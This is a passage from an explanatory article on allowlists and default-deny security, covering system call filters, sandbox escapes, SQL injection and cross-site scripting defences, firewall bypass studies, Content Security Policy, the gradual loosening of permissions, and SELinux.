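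Another mistake was to overlook indirect routes. Suppose one sandboxed program can read private data but can't use the network, and another can use the network but can't read the data. If both can access the same part of the disk, the first may be able to leave the data there for the second to send out, and neither program would break its own rules.

Refusing a call can also make a program less secure. Some programs start with administrator rights and then make a system call to give them up. Garfinkel found several that didn't check whether this call succeeded, so if a sandbox refused it, they kept running with full administrator rights. He recommended allowing all calls that reduce a program's powers, or stopping the program altogether. This is an exception to Saltzer and Schroeder's argument that mistakes under default-deny tend to be safe.

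The most serious problem was that a program could change a file name after a checker had approved it. The checker would read the name from the program's memory, and the kernel would then read it again to open the file. Between the two reads, another part of the program could change the name. Watson (2007), in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers*, examined 23 checkers that came with one toolkit and found such flaws in 16 of them. His attacks on this toolkit and two other systems succeeded every time. The checkers that looked only at the call's number were safe, because the program couldn't change the number after the check. Seccomp avoids the problem in the same way, which is why it can't check file names. Landlock and unveil can restrict files safely because the kernel applies their rules as it opens the file, so it doesn't read the name a second time.

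### Attacks made of permitted calls

Even a checker without such flaws can fail if an attacker needs only permitted calls. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, demonstrated this on pH, a program that learned which sequences of six calls were normal for an application and reacted to unfamiliar ones. They trained pH on a file server for two days, and it then detected an existing attack on that server.

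The original attack needed three calls that the server had never made during training. One of them started a command window for the attacker. Wagner and Soto replaced this step with one that needed only familiar calls, adding an administrator account to the password file. They then wrote a program that searched for harmless calls to put between the harmful ones, so that every group of six consecutive calls would look normal. Almost any call can serve as padding because an attacker can make it fail, for instance by asking to open a file that doesn't exist. They found a sequence of more than 100 calls that raised no alarm, only eight of which carried out the attack.

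Wagner and Soto checked the sequence against the database of normal behaviour but did not run it as a live attack. Their result still counts against simpler filters such as seccomp, which ignore the order of calls, so an attacker wouldn't need the padding. Zeng and colleagues were more favourable to simple filters. They concluded that if attackers can imitate normal sequences anyway, a plain list of calls gives up little protection and is much easier to make.

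The list did force the attackers to give up their command window and find another plan. Whether this matters depends on what the remaining calls can do. The new plan would also have failed on a server that could not write to the password file.

### How detailed should a list be?

A more detailed list takes more power away from a program. An application allowlist can only approve or refuse the whole PDF viewer. Pledge can remove the viewer's access to the network, a seccomp filter can remove single calls, and a list for each phase can remove calls that the viewer needs only when it starts. But more detailed lists need more upkeep. Zeng and colleagues' lists must be remade whenever the program or one of its libraries changes, whereas a pledge to use "stdio" and "rpath" can stay the same through many updates.

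A more detailed list of permitted calls doesn't prevent harm that comes from combining them. A mail program has to read files to send attachments, and it has to use the network. Stealing a tax return takes the same calls as emailing it to an accountant. No list of calls can separate the two, because the difference lies in what the user wanted.

Call filtering therefore works best on programs that can do their job without some of the calls needed to cause the harm. The PDF viewer is a good candidate because it reads files but doesn't need the network. A program that needs both is a poor candidate unless its developers can split it into parts that each need less.

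### Browsers

Browsers are the best-known example of this kind of splitting. Chrome runs the code that interprets web pages in separate sandboxed processes called renderers, which can't open the user's files or use the network directly. On Linux, the sandbox relies partly on seccomp. When a renderer needs something outside the sandbox, it sends a request to a more privileged part of the browser, which allows or refuses it. An attacker who takes over a renderer usually needs a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

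Attackers still escape sandboxes. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 before a patch was available. Fewer than 10% were in browsers, a marked decrease from 2021 and 2022, while 44% were in operating systems. The researchers, who work for Google, take the decrease as a sign that browser defences are working, but add that attackers have also become better at hiding. The browser share may also understate the danger of browsing the web, since an attack can begin in the browser and then exploit a flaw in the operating system.

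The report describes five escapes from browser sandboxes, none of which exploited a general flaw in the sandbox itself. One depended on how Windows handles references to system objects, one used a flaw in the part of Android that runs apps, and three involved software for graphics chips. Web pages need graphics, so the sandbox has to let a renderer's drawing requests through. In those three cases, the attackers sent requests that the graphics software mishandled.

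Charrier and colleagues also describe an unsandboxed Samsung service that scanned the pictures on a phone and read the image files with its full privileges. Attackers needed only one flaw in the service to reach all the photos and videos in the phone's media library, whereas they combined three flaws in two of the browser attacks.

Sandboxes also have flaws, and AI has made them easier to find. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that an AI agent found one that had been in Chrome for more than 13 years. An attacker who controlled a renderer could trick the more powerful part of the browser into reading the user's files, making the browser a confused deputy. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two versions of Chrome in 2026, more than in the previous 23 versions combined, though that total isn't limited to sandbox escapes. Google also says that sandboxing slows the browser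 down, and it plans to write more components in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, so that they can run safely outside a sandbox.

### Containers

Containers isolate programs less than many people assume, because all the containers on a machine share its kernel. A flaw in a permitted call may let a program in one container take over the machine and all the other containers on it. Docker applies a default system call filter automatically, but Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, has traditionally left filtering off unless an administrator turns it on.

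The software that sets up containers can also have flaws. In November 2025, the maintainers of runc, which starts containers for both Docker and Kubernetes, disclosed three flaws that could let a malicious container escape. An attacker could redirect runc to the wrong file while it was preparing the container, in part by changing something after runc had checked it but before runc used it. Garfinkel and Watson had described the same kind of timing flaw about 20 years earlier.

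Organisations that run strangers' code often put each customer in a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. Virtual machines use more memory and start more slowly, but an intruder who defeats that kernel still has to get through the software that runs the virtual machine. That software has flaws too. Baviskar and colleagues report that one testing tool found 35 previously unknown flaws in QEMU and VirtualBox, two widely used products.

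## Checking input: accepting known-good or filtering known-bad

Allowlists and sandboxes limit which programs run and what they can reach, but a web application also has to accept text from strangers. A shop's website, for example, searches its customer database and shows reviews to visitors. If the site mishandles what somebody types into a form, the database or a visitor's browser may run the text as a command.

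### How text becomes a command

Most websites query their databases in a language called SQL. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes advice on web security, describes a common mistake in OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*. The program builds a query by joining a fixed command to whatever the customer typed as a name. For a customer called Smith, the result might be:

`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'Smith'`

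The quotation marks show the database where the name begins and ends. The name O'Brien breaks the query, because the database treats the apostrophe as the closing mark and tries to read the rest of the name as part of the command. O'Brien only gets an error message. But in an attack called SQL injection, somebody types valid SQL after the apostrophe to change what the query does, such as making it return every customer's balance. Like Tymshare's compiler, the application is then a confused deputy, because it uses its own access to the database on a stranger's behalf.

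Cross-site scripting does something similar to a browser. Web pages are written in HTML, which uses tags in angle brackets to mark both formatting and scripts. If a site copies a review into its page unchanged, a reviewer who types `<b>great</b>` makes the word bold. A reviewer could insert a script in the same way, and it would run in the browser of everyone who opened the page. The browser can't distinguish this script from the shop's own, so the script could place orders in the reader's name.

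### A filter and a postcode rule

One defence is a filter that removes or refuses text matching known attacks. Another is a rule that accepts only text in a defined form. A US postcode, for instance, has five digits, sometimes followed by a hyphen and four more, so a rule for postcodes rejects any entry containing a letter, an apostrophe or an angle bracket. The developer can write this rule without knowing anything about attacks. The program must check the whole entry against the rule, because a rule that only looks for a postcode somewhere in the text would also accept whatever surrounds it.

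The postcode rule will wrongly refuse British and Canadian codes, which contain letters. Customers abroad will soon complain, but a gap in a filter for known-bad input may go unnoticed, as Saltzer and Schroeder's argument about mistakes implies. According to MITRE's catalogue entry on incomplete blocklists, these lists often cover only the best-known bad inputs.

Filters can also miss bad input because the same text can be written in several ways. In Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. The two look identical, but a simple search for one won't find the other. *IDS01-J. Normalize strings before validating them*, a coding rule from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, therefore tells developers to convert text to a standard form before checking it. If the program converts the text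 afterwards, the conversion may produce a character the filter would have blocked.

### Firewalls that misread requests

A web application firewall applies such filters to requests before they reach the application. It is usually default-allow, blocking only requests that match a blocklist. It appeals to organisations with old applications because they can install it without changing the applications' code.

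Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025), in *WAFFLED*, tested five popular firewalls with their default settings. They put the firewalls in front of seven web frameworks, the ready-made code on which developers build applications. They took simple attacks that the firewalls blocked and altered the text around them, leaving the attacks themselves unchanged. They sent 373,670 requests and, after removing duplicates, found 1,207 cases in which a firewall let an attack through and the framework read it. The abstract lists all five firewalls as bypassed, but the detailed results show no successful bypass of Amazon's.

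The attacks got through because the firewall and the framework interpreted the same request differently. In one example, they used different markers to separate the parts of a message, so the firewall never examined the part that contained the attack. Most firewalls also failed open, letting through requests they couldn't parse. The researchers counted these cases only if the framework could parse the request, since otherwise more than half of the altered requests would have looked like successful attacks.

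The 1,207 cases don't show how often firewalls fail in practice, because the researchers were searching for weaknesses. They sorted the cases into only 24 types and reported them to the suppliers, who may have fixed many since. They also built a tool that checks whether requests follow the published standards and corrects or refuses those that don't. The tool stopped every bypass in the study.

OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* calls web application firewalls unreliable and advises against using them to prevent cross-site scripting. Some of these attacks take place entirely inside the browser, where the firewall can't detect them.

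Marcus Ranum used an allowlist for the same job. In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, he describes an online banking site with a load balancer, a device that distributes requests among servers. His client wanted the load balancer to divert known attacks, but Ranum persuaded them to give it a complete list of correctly structured web addresses and divert everything else to a locked-down server that offered only images and error pages. He reported that the site had held up well, though this is a single case from a committed advocate of default-deny. The list was easy to write because a bank decides which addresses its own site uses, whereas it has no control over customers' names or what they write in their messages.

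### Names, free text and formatted comments

A rule that allows only the letters A to Z in a name would reject O'Brien, Anne-Marie and anyone who writes their name in another alphabet. Allowing apostrophes lets O'Brien register, but it also admits the character that broke the query.

Free text is harder still to validate. On a programming forum, someone asking for help with SQL has to post SQL, which may look exactly like an attack. ipsec.pl's *Input validation of free-form Unicode text in Python* quotes OWASP as calling free-text fields the most difficult to validate. The training organisation CodePath recommends allowlists wherever developers can list the legitimate values, and blocklists only for open-ended input such as free text. But a blocklist would again miss unfamiliar attacks and reject the programmer's question.

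Some sites also let people format their comments, so they have to accept some HTML. OWASP's *C5* (2018) explains that HTML is too complex for simple pattern-matching, and recommends a library that can parse and clean it. Such a library, called a sanitiser, typically keeps an approved set of tags, such as those for bold text and links, and removes the rest. This allowlist covers only formatting, so the comment can contain any words. But the sanitiser has to interpret the HTML as the browser will, and OWASP warns that people regularly discover ways around sanitisers as browsers change. Altering a comment after cleaning it can also make it dangerous again.

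An entry in the correct form can still cause harm. If a bank's website shows the balance of any account number it receives, a customer can type a neighbour's number and see that balance. The bank has to check separately whether the customer may see that account. A review written in ordinary English can also send readers to a fraudulent shop, and no rule about which characters are allowed would stop it.

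### Keeping data and commands apart

The trouble with O'Brien's name arose because the program mixed it into a command. A parameterised query keeps the two apart:

1. The developer writes the command with a placeholder where the name belongs: `SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?`
2. The program gives the database this command and, separately, the text that the customer typed.
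3. The database treats the text only as a value to search for, whatever characters it contains.

O'Brien now gets the right balance. If an attacker types a piece of SQL, the database looks for a customer with that name and finds nobody. The developer doesn't have to predict attacks or decide which names are legitimate, so the method avoids both the filter's wrong allows and the allowlist's wrong denies. This is why OWASP lists parameterised queries first among its defences against SQL injection. OWASP strongly discourages the older method of marking every special character in the input as harmless, because the details vary between databases and are easy to get wrong.

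Placeholders can stand for values but not for table names, column names or sort order. An allowlist works well for these because there are few choices and the developer knows them all. If a customer can sort purchases by date or price, the program can match the choice to one of two column names in its own code and refuse anything else.

Parameterised queries work only where developers use them, and a large application may contain thousands of queries. OWASP therefore also recommends least privilege for the application's database account. A login page needs to read usernames and passwords but not change them, so an attacker who finds a flaw in that page shouldn't be able to change them either.

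The equivalent for web pages is output encoding. Before putting a review into a page, the program replaces each `<` with `&lt;`, which a browser displays as an angle bracket but doesn't treat as the start of a tag. Readers then see what the reviewer typed, including any tags.

The right encoding depends on where the text will appear, since HTML, web addresses and scripts have different rules. Programs usually have to check incoming text before its destination is known. The same surname might go into a database, a web page and a script, and be harmless in one and dangerous in another. OWASP therefore recommends encoding text as close as possible to the point where the program displays it. Modern web frameworks do much of this automatically, but developers can switch the protection off, for example to display formatted comments.

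Checking the form of input is still worthwhile. It catches typing errors and nonsensical orders, and it gives attackers fewer options if the developer has left a query unprotected. GitHub's *Validate all the things* (2022) suggests that it may be the most useful single habit for making software more secure, but calls it a secondary defence against some attacks.

### Lists of approved script sources

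Developers sometimes forget to encode a piece of text, so browsers offer a second line of defence called Content Security Policy. With each page, a website can send the browser a policy that lists the sites from which the page may load scripts. The browser refuses scripts from anywhere else. It also refuses inline scripts, which are written directly into the page, unless the policy allows them. If an attacker inserts a script, it should then not run.

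In practice, these lists gave very little protection. Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016), in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, searched about 106 billion pages in Google's index and found 26,011 different policies. An attacker who could insert text into a page could easily get around 94.72% of them. Some of these policies had other purposes or only recorded violations, but the result was almost the same for the 22,425 that actively tried to restrict scripts. The researchers also looked separately at 2,437 strict policies, which neither allowed all inline scripts nor approved every site:

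| Weakness | Policies restricting scripts | Strict policies |
|---|---|---|
| Allows all inline scripts | 88% | 0% |
| Approves scripts from any site | 21% | 0% |
| Has no rule for plug-ins, which can also run scripts | 9% | 14% |
| Approves a site with content that attackers can exploit | 79% | 42% |
| At least one of these | 95% | 51% |

Many sites probably allowed inline scripts because their pages already depended on them, and removing them would have meant rewriting much of the code. The last weakness is harder to avoid, because approving a site means approving every script it offers, much as a publisher rule approves everything a company signs. Some sites return scripts that include text chosen by whoever requests them. Others host AngularJS, a popular library that can carry out instructions contained in a page. Neither is dangerous by itself, so the site's owner has little reason to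 remove it, but an attacker can use either to run commands on a page whose policy approves the site. Of the 15 sites that policies approved most often, 14 had such content, though for two of them the attack also required another weakness in the policy.

Short lists were fairly safe, but the typical policy approved 12 sites, and the researchers could get around 94.8% of policies of that length. They concluded that maintaining a secure list for a complex application was infeasible. Their automated checks looked for only a few kinds of exploitable content, so the true failure rate may have been higher. But a weak policy doesn't by itself make a website vulnerable, because an attacker still has to find a way to insert text.

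The researchers proposed replacing the list of sites with a nonce, a random token that the server creates each time it sends a page. The server puts the token in the policy and on each of the page's own scripts, and the browser runs only scripts that carry it. An attacker can't guess the token, so an inserted script won't run even if it comes from a well-known site. The researchers also proposed a setting called strict-dynamic, which lets a trusted script load others without a token.

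Google had tried both methods on Google Maps Activities, an application with 4 million monthly users. Its list of approved sources needed five major changes in 2015 and still contained an exploitable entry. The developers then switched to tokens and had not needed to change the policy again by the time the study appeared. With strict-dynamic, however, an attacker who can choose the address from which a trusted script loads another script can make the browser run whatever is there. A list of approved sites would have limited the attacker to addresses on those sites.

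### Script policies since 2016

Lists of sites can also become unsafe after they are written. In *Complex Security Policy*, Roth, Barron and colleagues used the Internet Archive to trace the policies of 10,000 popular websites over several years. They found that attackers could bypass even seemingly secure lists through entries with expired or misspelt domain names, which anyone might be able to register.

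Tokens have failed too, because many websites reuse them. Golinelli, Bonomi and Crispo (2023), in *The Nonce-nce of Web Security*, examined 50,000 popular websites and found 2,271 that used tokens. Of these, 598 (26%) sent the same token more than once, and 561 of those sent it to different visitors, so an attacker could learn it by opening the page. For 256 of the 598, the only cause was a cache, a server that stores copies of pages to deliver them faster. These are harder to exploit because the stored copy doesn't contain the attacker's script. In the other 342, the website's own code repeated the token.

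Most policies still allow inline scripts. HTTP Archive's 2025 Web Almanac reports that about 92% of websites with a rule for scripts include this permission, while about 20% use tokens and 10% use strict-dynamic. The 92% overstates the problem, because browsers that support tokens ignore the permission when a policy also contains a token. But since only about 20% of these sites use tokens, at least roughly 72% have the permission without a token. The 2016 figure was 88%, so there may have been some improvement, but the studies counted differently.

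Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* gives a much lower figure for June 2026. Of 170,057 websites with a policy, 46.8% allowed inline scripts and 24.7% used tokens. This count includes policies that don't restrict scripts at all, so it can't be compared directly with HTTP Archive's. Report URI, which sells a service for monitoring these policies, argues that continuing to allow inline scripts is often rational, because an owner who blocks them without knowing every script on every page may break the site.

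A newer browser feature called Trusted Types enforces the separation of data and commands more directly. When a script tries to insert plain text where the browser might read it as code, the browser refuses unless the text has passed through a function that the developer has approved. OWASP describes Trusted Types as one of the few controls that eliminate whole classes of cross-site scripting. Report URI found it on 318 of the 170,057 websites.

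## How firewall rules and allowlists grow lax

Exception creep is the gradual loosening of a default-deny policy as administrators add permissions and rarely remove them. They add one when somebody complains that the policy blocks something legitimate. A permission that is no longer needed doesn't stop anyone from working, so nobody complains about it and it stays in place.

### How one rule loosens

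The small office described earlier had a default-deny firewall with five rules, which stopped an employee from using an AI model on an office computer from home. Suppose that the administrator adds a sixth rule to allow this. Over the next few years, it might change as follows:

| Event | What the sixth rule allows afterwards |
|---|---|
| The employee complains | the employee's home address can reach port 11434 on one office computer |
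| The home address changes, and the employee complains again | any address can reach port 11434 on that computer |
| The employee installs a second service, which uses another port | any address can reach any port on that computer |
| The employee leaves | the same |
| The payroll server takes over the old computer's network address | any address can reach any port on the payroll server |

Each edit solved a real problem, and the last and worst change happened without anyone editing the firewall. The employee needed only one more port, but the third version of the rule allowed much more. Broad rules save work for both the people who request access and the people who grant it. Dark Reading's *Cloud Apps Still Demand Way More Privileges Than They Use* explains that services and accounts often request every permission they might need so that nobody has to ask again. Application allowlists can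 loosen in the same way. If two updates in a row stop the accounting program Ledger from opening, the administrator may replace its hash rule with one that allows everything in its folder.

Administrators also write broad rules because they don't know exactly what caused a refusal. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) found that many worked by trial and error, loosening one setting after another until the request went through. In about 38% of cases, the fix introduced a security mistake. The paper attributes this partly to error messages, which often give too little information to identify the setting that needs to change.

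Temporary permissions can outlast their purpose when nobody sets an end date. A contractor who needs two weeks' access to move a database will ask for it, but has little reason to report that the work is finished. If the employee who requested a rule has left, the administrator may find nobody who knows what it is for. The administrator then has a reason to leave the rule in place, because deleting it might break something and keeping it causes no visible problems.

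Someone outside the organisation can also loosen a list. Many AWS customers use ready-made policies that Amazon maintains. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) recalls that in December 2021 AWS mistakenly added the right to read stored files to a policy for its support service, which was supposed to see only information about the files.

### A simple model

To estimate how quickly unneeded permissions can build up, suppose that an administrator adds *a* permissions per month and that people need each one for *m* months on average. Each month, the administrator also checks a random share *r* of the list and deletes any stale (no longer needed) entries.

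The number of needed entries settles at a × m. From then on, *a* entries become stale each month and the checks remove a share *r* of the stale ones. These balance when the list contains a/r stale entries. With invented but plausible figures of a = 10, m = 12 and r = 1/12, the list settles at:

- 10 × 12 = 120 needed entries
- 10 / (1/12) = 120 stale entries

So half of the 240 entries are stale, even though the administrator checks 20 a month. Without any checks, a list that started empty would have 600 entries after five years, and about 480 of them would be stale.

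The stale share of the list is 1/(1 + rm), which doesn't depend on *a*, so approving fewer requests makes the list shorter but leaves the same proportion stale. To cut the stale share from a half to a tenth, the administrator would have to check three quarters of the list every month, or about 100 entries instead of 20.

The administrator can also halve the average number of stale entries without doing more checks. Random checks miss some entries for years. If the administrator instead uses the same 240 checks to review the whole list once a year, the number of stale entries rises from zero to 120 between reviews and averages 60.

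The model's main weakness is that it treats all entries alike. A rule for a computer that no longer exists does no harm until another machine gets its address, whereas one rule that allows everything can make the rest of the list ineffective.

### Errors in company firewalls

Companies rarely let outsiders see their firewall rules, because the rules would help an intruder. Avishai Wool, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University, had unusual access because he had co-founded a company that sells software for checking such rules. In *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (2004), he examined 37 rule sets that he had collected from Check Point firewalls in 2000 and 2001. They averaged 144 rules, and the largest had 2,671.

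He looked for 12 errors that broke widely accepted guidelines, such as letting outsiders manage the firewall. Nine of the 12 appeared in more than half of the rule sets. Almost 80% of the firewalls had at least one rule that let any service into the network, and a similar share could be managed over insecure connections. Every firewall had at least one error, and all but one had two or more.

Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, repeated the exercise with a larger sample:

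| | 2004 study | 2010 study |
|---|---|---|
| Rule sets | 37 from Check Point | 54 from Check Point, 30 from Cisco |
| Collected in | 2000–2001 | 2003–2005 |
| Kinds of error | 12, most specific to Check Point | 36, applicable to both makers |
| Effect of newer software | fewer errors (7.2 on average, against 9.6) | no significant effect |

Serious errors were still common. More than 60% of the firewalls had a rule that let some machines reach any destination with any service, and 42% let outsiders reach Microsoft's file-sharing services, which several internet worms had used to spread. The two studies covered different errors, so they don't show whether firewalls had improved overall.

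Changes to default settings may explain why newer software helped only in the first study. Check Point had changed some of its defaults, which removed several of the 12 errors from newly installed firewalls. Customers who upgraded an existing firewall kept their old, insecure settings. The second study counted only errors in rules that administrators had written themselves, and better defaults don't correct those.

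Both studies found more errors in more complex rule sets. In the second, Wool measured a Check Point firewall's complexity by multiplying the number of rules by the number of network connections and adding the number of named machines and groups. The number of errors was then roughly

8 × log₁₀(complexity) − 10

This predicts 14 of the 36 errors at a complexity of 1,000 and 22 at 10,000. Wool concluded that complex rule sets are too hard for administrators to manage and advised companies to install a separate firewall for a new part of the network instead of adding rules to the main one.

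The correlation supports this advice less than it seems to. Wool counted each kind of error once, however many rules contained it, so a longer list would have more kinds of error even if administrators wrote every rule with equal care. Splitting a firewall may also increase the total number of errors to fix. For example, a firewall with 200 rules, 200 named machines and four connections has a complexity of 1,000 and about 14 predicted errors. Dividing it into two equal firewalls with two connections each would give each a complexity of 300 and about 10 predicted errors. Each part of the network would be exposed to fewer errors, but the administrator would have about 20 to fix instead of 14.

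Neither sample was random. The companies had paid for an audit or bought auditing software, perhaps because they knew they had a problem, and Wool had a commercial interest in finding errors. Both studies also looked at each firewall only once, so they can't show whether rules had loosened over the years or were too broad from the start. In the first study, firewalls on Sun computers had the most errors, although they were the most expensive. Wool suggested that they tended to be older and more complex, and to have had several administrators, which is a hint that their rules had loosened over time.

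### Unused permissions in cloud accounts

Cloud companies keep detailed records of permissions and their use, so unused permissions are easier to count in the cloud. Most of the published figures come from companies that sell security products. Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that people and programs used 1% of the permissions they were given. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* put the figure at 2% and classed half of all permissions as high-risk. Sonrai Security's *Why 92% of Cloud Permissions Are Never Used* implies that 8% are used. Dark Reading cites a figure of 5.3% from the security company Permiso.

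These percentages are hard to interpret because the companies may count different things. Microsoft's 2024 report mentions 209 million identities (accounts for people or programs) but only 51,000 permissions, so it must be counting kinds of permission rather than individual grants. A single grant of "everything in the storage service" can count as more than a hundred unused permissions, although an administrator could remove it by editing one line.

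Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) defines its terms more clearly. Oso, which sells software for controlling permissions, examined 2.4 million users of business applications and found that they used less than 4% of their permissions in 90 days. But according to Security Buzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance*, users who did anything in that period used 17% of theirs. If active and inactive users had similar numbers of permissions, about a quarter of the users were active (4/17). Much of the problem may therefore be dormant accounts, which an organisation can close without working out which permissions each job requires.

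A permission can go unused for months and still be needed. One that someone uses on one day a year has about a 75% chance of going unused in any given 90-day period.

Yeboah-Duako and Datta, researchers at the University of Massachusetts, studied 789 open-source applications for AWS Lambda, a service that runs small pieces of code on request. They listed the AWS operations each application's code could call, then compared the permissions those operations required with the permissions the application had. About 48% of the applications had more permissions than they seemed to need. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. The averages in the study's introduction and results differ, so the medians are a safer guide.

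Wildcards that grant a whole group of permissions accounted for most of the excess. Of the 789 applications, 184 used wildcards for actions, and judging from the study's figures, those 184 had about 98% of all the permissions granted. Seven allowed every action on everything in the account. Most developers also wrote one policy for the whole application. In a task-management program, for example, all five functions had the same six permissions, though each needed only one, so an intruder who took over the function that lists tasks could also have deleted tasks.

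Some of the excess permissions seem to have built up over time. One application had 126 permissions for an image-recognition service that its code never called, perhaps because the developers had removed the feature or never built it. In another, 517 of 570 permissions were for a software installation tool that the running program didn't need. But many permissions were probably too broad from the start. The applications came from public code collections, so some may be demonstrations that never held valuable data. The analysis can also miss calls that a program makes through other people's code, so some permissions that look unnecessary may be needed.

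### Expiry dates and named owners

An expiry date removes a permission that would otherwise stay in place after everyone forgot about it. Anyone who still needs it has to ask again. Under the Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model changes* (2023), organisations at Maturity Level 2 or above must disable privileged access to data stores after 12 months unless somebody confirms that it is still needed. The directorate's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) recommends letting outside service providers connect only during approved periods.

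No published trial seems to have measured how much expiry dates improve security. Their main drawback is that needed permissions can expire too. If the 120 needed permissions in the model come up for renewal each year and people forget to renew 5% of them, the policy will block six legitimate uses. A warning before the expiry date helps if it goes to someone who still works at the organization. People may also start renewing every permission without reviewing it, in which case the dates achieve little.

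A named owner gives the administrator someone to ask. The 2026 manual recommends a register of AI agents that records each agent's owner, purpose and permissions. Keeping the register up to date takes work. An owner's name is useless once that person has left, so it is safer to record a job title as well and transfer the entries when somebody leaves. Owners also have little reason to give up access they might want later.

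### Removing what the logs show is unused

AWS has a tool that shows when somebody last used a permission and can write a narrower policy from recent activity. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) recommends using the tool regularly, but warns that the new policy may be too strict.

Research on generating policies from logs supports the warning. In some experiments in *The Next 700 Policy Miners* (2019), the logs covered only 7% of possible requests. The resulting policies allowed at least 40% of later legitimate requests, and sometimes 80%. Generating a policy this way saves an administrator a lot of work, but one that refused up to 60% of legitimate requests would be unusable without corrections. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) cites earlier researchers who concluded that no such method produces a completely accurate policy and that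 people have to revise the result.

Analysing code can reveal which permissions an application needs for operations it hasn't performed yet. Yeboah-Duako and Datta removed the apparently unneeded permissions from five applications and managed to run four of them. Only one function broke because of a missing permission. This is encouraging, but their tests may not have covered every rare situation.

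The greatest danger is removing a permission that people need only in an emergency. Suppose an unused permission left on the list has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10,000 loss, an expected cost of $100. If there is a 20% chance somebody will need it and a refusal costs $20, removing it costs $4 on average. For permission to restore a company's backups, the chance of somebody needing it might be 5% and the cost of delay $100,000, so removing it would cost $5,000 on average.

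Organisations can reduce this risk by practising emergencies before they trim the list, so that the logs show which permissions are used when restoring a backup or switching to the spare data centre. They can also disable a doubtful permission for a few weeks before deleting it, and restore it at once if someone who needs it complains. This works well for everyday permissions but not for emergency ones.

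### Testing the rules

Software can check a rule set for the kinds of error that Wool counted, but it can't easily determine whether a permission is necessary, because that depends on what the organisation does. Wool didn't know which machines were web servers, for example. He therefore counted an error only if outsiders could send web requests to more than 256 addresses, so a rule that exposed 200 office computers would have passed.

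An organisation can write better tests for itself. It can list some requests that must succeed, such as incoming mail, and others that must fail, such as a connection from the internet to the payroll server, and try them all after every rule change. In the office example, if the administrator had also run such a test after network changes, it would have caught the sixth rule as soon as the payroll server took over the old address. The tests need upkeep too, and they catch only problems that somebody thought to test for.

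Other tools are meant to prevent overly broad fixes. *Multiview* describes one that, after a system refuses a request, tests different changes to the system's settings to find those that would allow the request while granting as little else as possible. It then shows the administrator how each of these changes would affect everyone's access.

### Australia's yearly review

Maturity Level 2 now requires yearly allowlist reviews, but ASD has not published figures on how many unneeded rules organisations remove in them. The 2026 manual recommends that every six months, administrators check the permissions of outside applications that can access an organisation's accounts and revoke any unused or excessive permissions.

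In the model, a yearly review of 240 entries costs $3,600, at 15 minutes each and $60 an hour. The review will achieve much less if the reviewers can't tell which entries are stale, because they are likely to keep anything they are unsure about to avoid complaints. If they recognise only half of the stale entries, the average number of stale entries on the list triples from 60 to 180.

A review can also leave some exceptions in place. ASD's *Essential Eight maturity model* tells organisations to keep exceptions few and narrow, get them approved and review them regularly. An organisation with suitable exceptions can still qualify for a maturity level. This is sensible, since some old systems can't meet every requirement, but it also means two organisations at the same level can have very different allowlists.

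### When is an allowlist no better than default-allow?

The number of entries in a rule set or allowlist is a poor measure of how lax it is. A firewall with 600 rules that each open one port on one machine can still refuse nearly everything, but if a single rule allows any service from anywhere to any machine, the default denial never applies.

A list can permit only a small share of all possible requests and still be insecure, because attackers look for the ones that work. For example, the typical list of approved script sources permitted only a tiny fraction of the web's sites but was still easy to get around.

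A better measure would start from what an intruder wants to achieve, such as reaching the payroll server from the internet or running an unapproved program. The organisation would list goals that an intruder could achieve under default-allow, with its other defences in place. Testers would then try to achieve each goal under the current allowlist, by any route it permits:

protection = goals the allowlist blocks / goals tested

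A score of 1 means the allowlist blocks every goal, and 0 means it is no better than default-allow. If a list blocks 18 of 20 goals when new but only 6 after five years, its score has fallen from 0.9 to 0.3. The organisation could give more weight to goals that would do more damage.

An allowlist can stop being worth its cost well before the score reaches zero. Suppose an organisation faces five attacks a year that would each cost $10,000, and spends $20,000 a year on upkeep and wrongly denied requests. If the score matches the share of attacks that the list stops, the list prevents $45,000 in losses at 90% but only $15,000 at 30%. Below 40%, the break-even point, default-allow would be cheaper unless the organisation can tighten the list at a reasonable cost.

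The score depends on the testers' ability, and a skilled intruder may find a route they missed. It is therefore more useful for comparing the same list from year to year, with equally capable testers and the same goals, than for predicting how many attacks the list will stop.

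## When administrators switch the controls off

An accurate, up-to-date allowlist protects nothing if an administrator has turned it off. People often advise turning off SELinux, a security system for Linux that the US National Security Agency originally developed.

### How SELinux works

On an ordinary Linux computer, the owner of a file decides who may use it. SELinux adds mandatory access control, a central set of rules that ordinary users and programs can't change. It attaches a label to every running program and every file. The most important part of the label is the type, and *Machine Learning-Based Security Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that SELinux refuses all access between types unless a rule allows it. A rule for a web server might be:

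`allow httpd_t httpd_sys_content_t : file read;`

This lets a program of type httpd_t, the web server, read files of type httpd_sys_content_t, the web pages. An intruder who takes over the web server can read the pages but not the staff's private files, even if their owners have opened those files to everyone. According to SUSE, which sells a version of Linux, the computer checks the ordinary permissions first and checks SELinux's rules only if those permissions allow the request, so SELinux can only restrict access further.

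SELinux has two working modes. In enforcing mode, it refuses whatever the rules don't allow. In permissive mode, it lets everything through and logs what it would have refused, like the audit mode of an application allowlist. An administrator can also disable SELinux completely.

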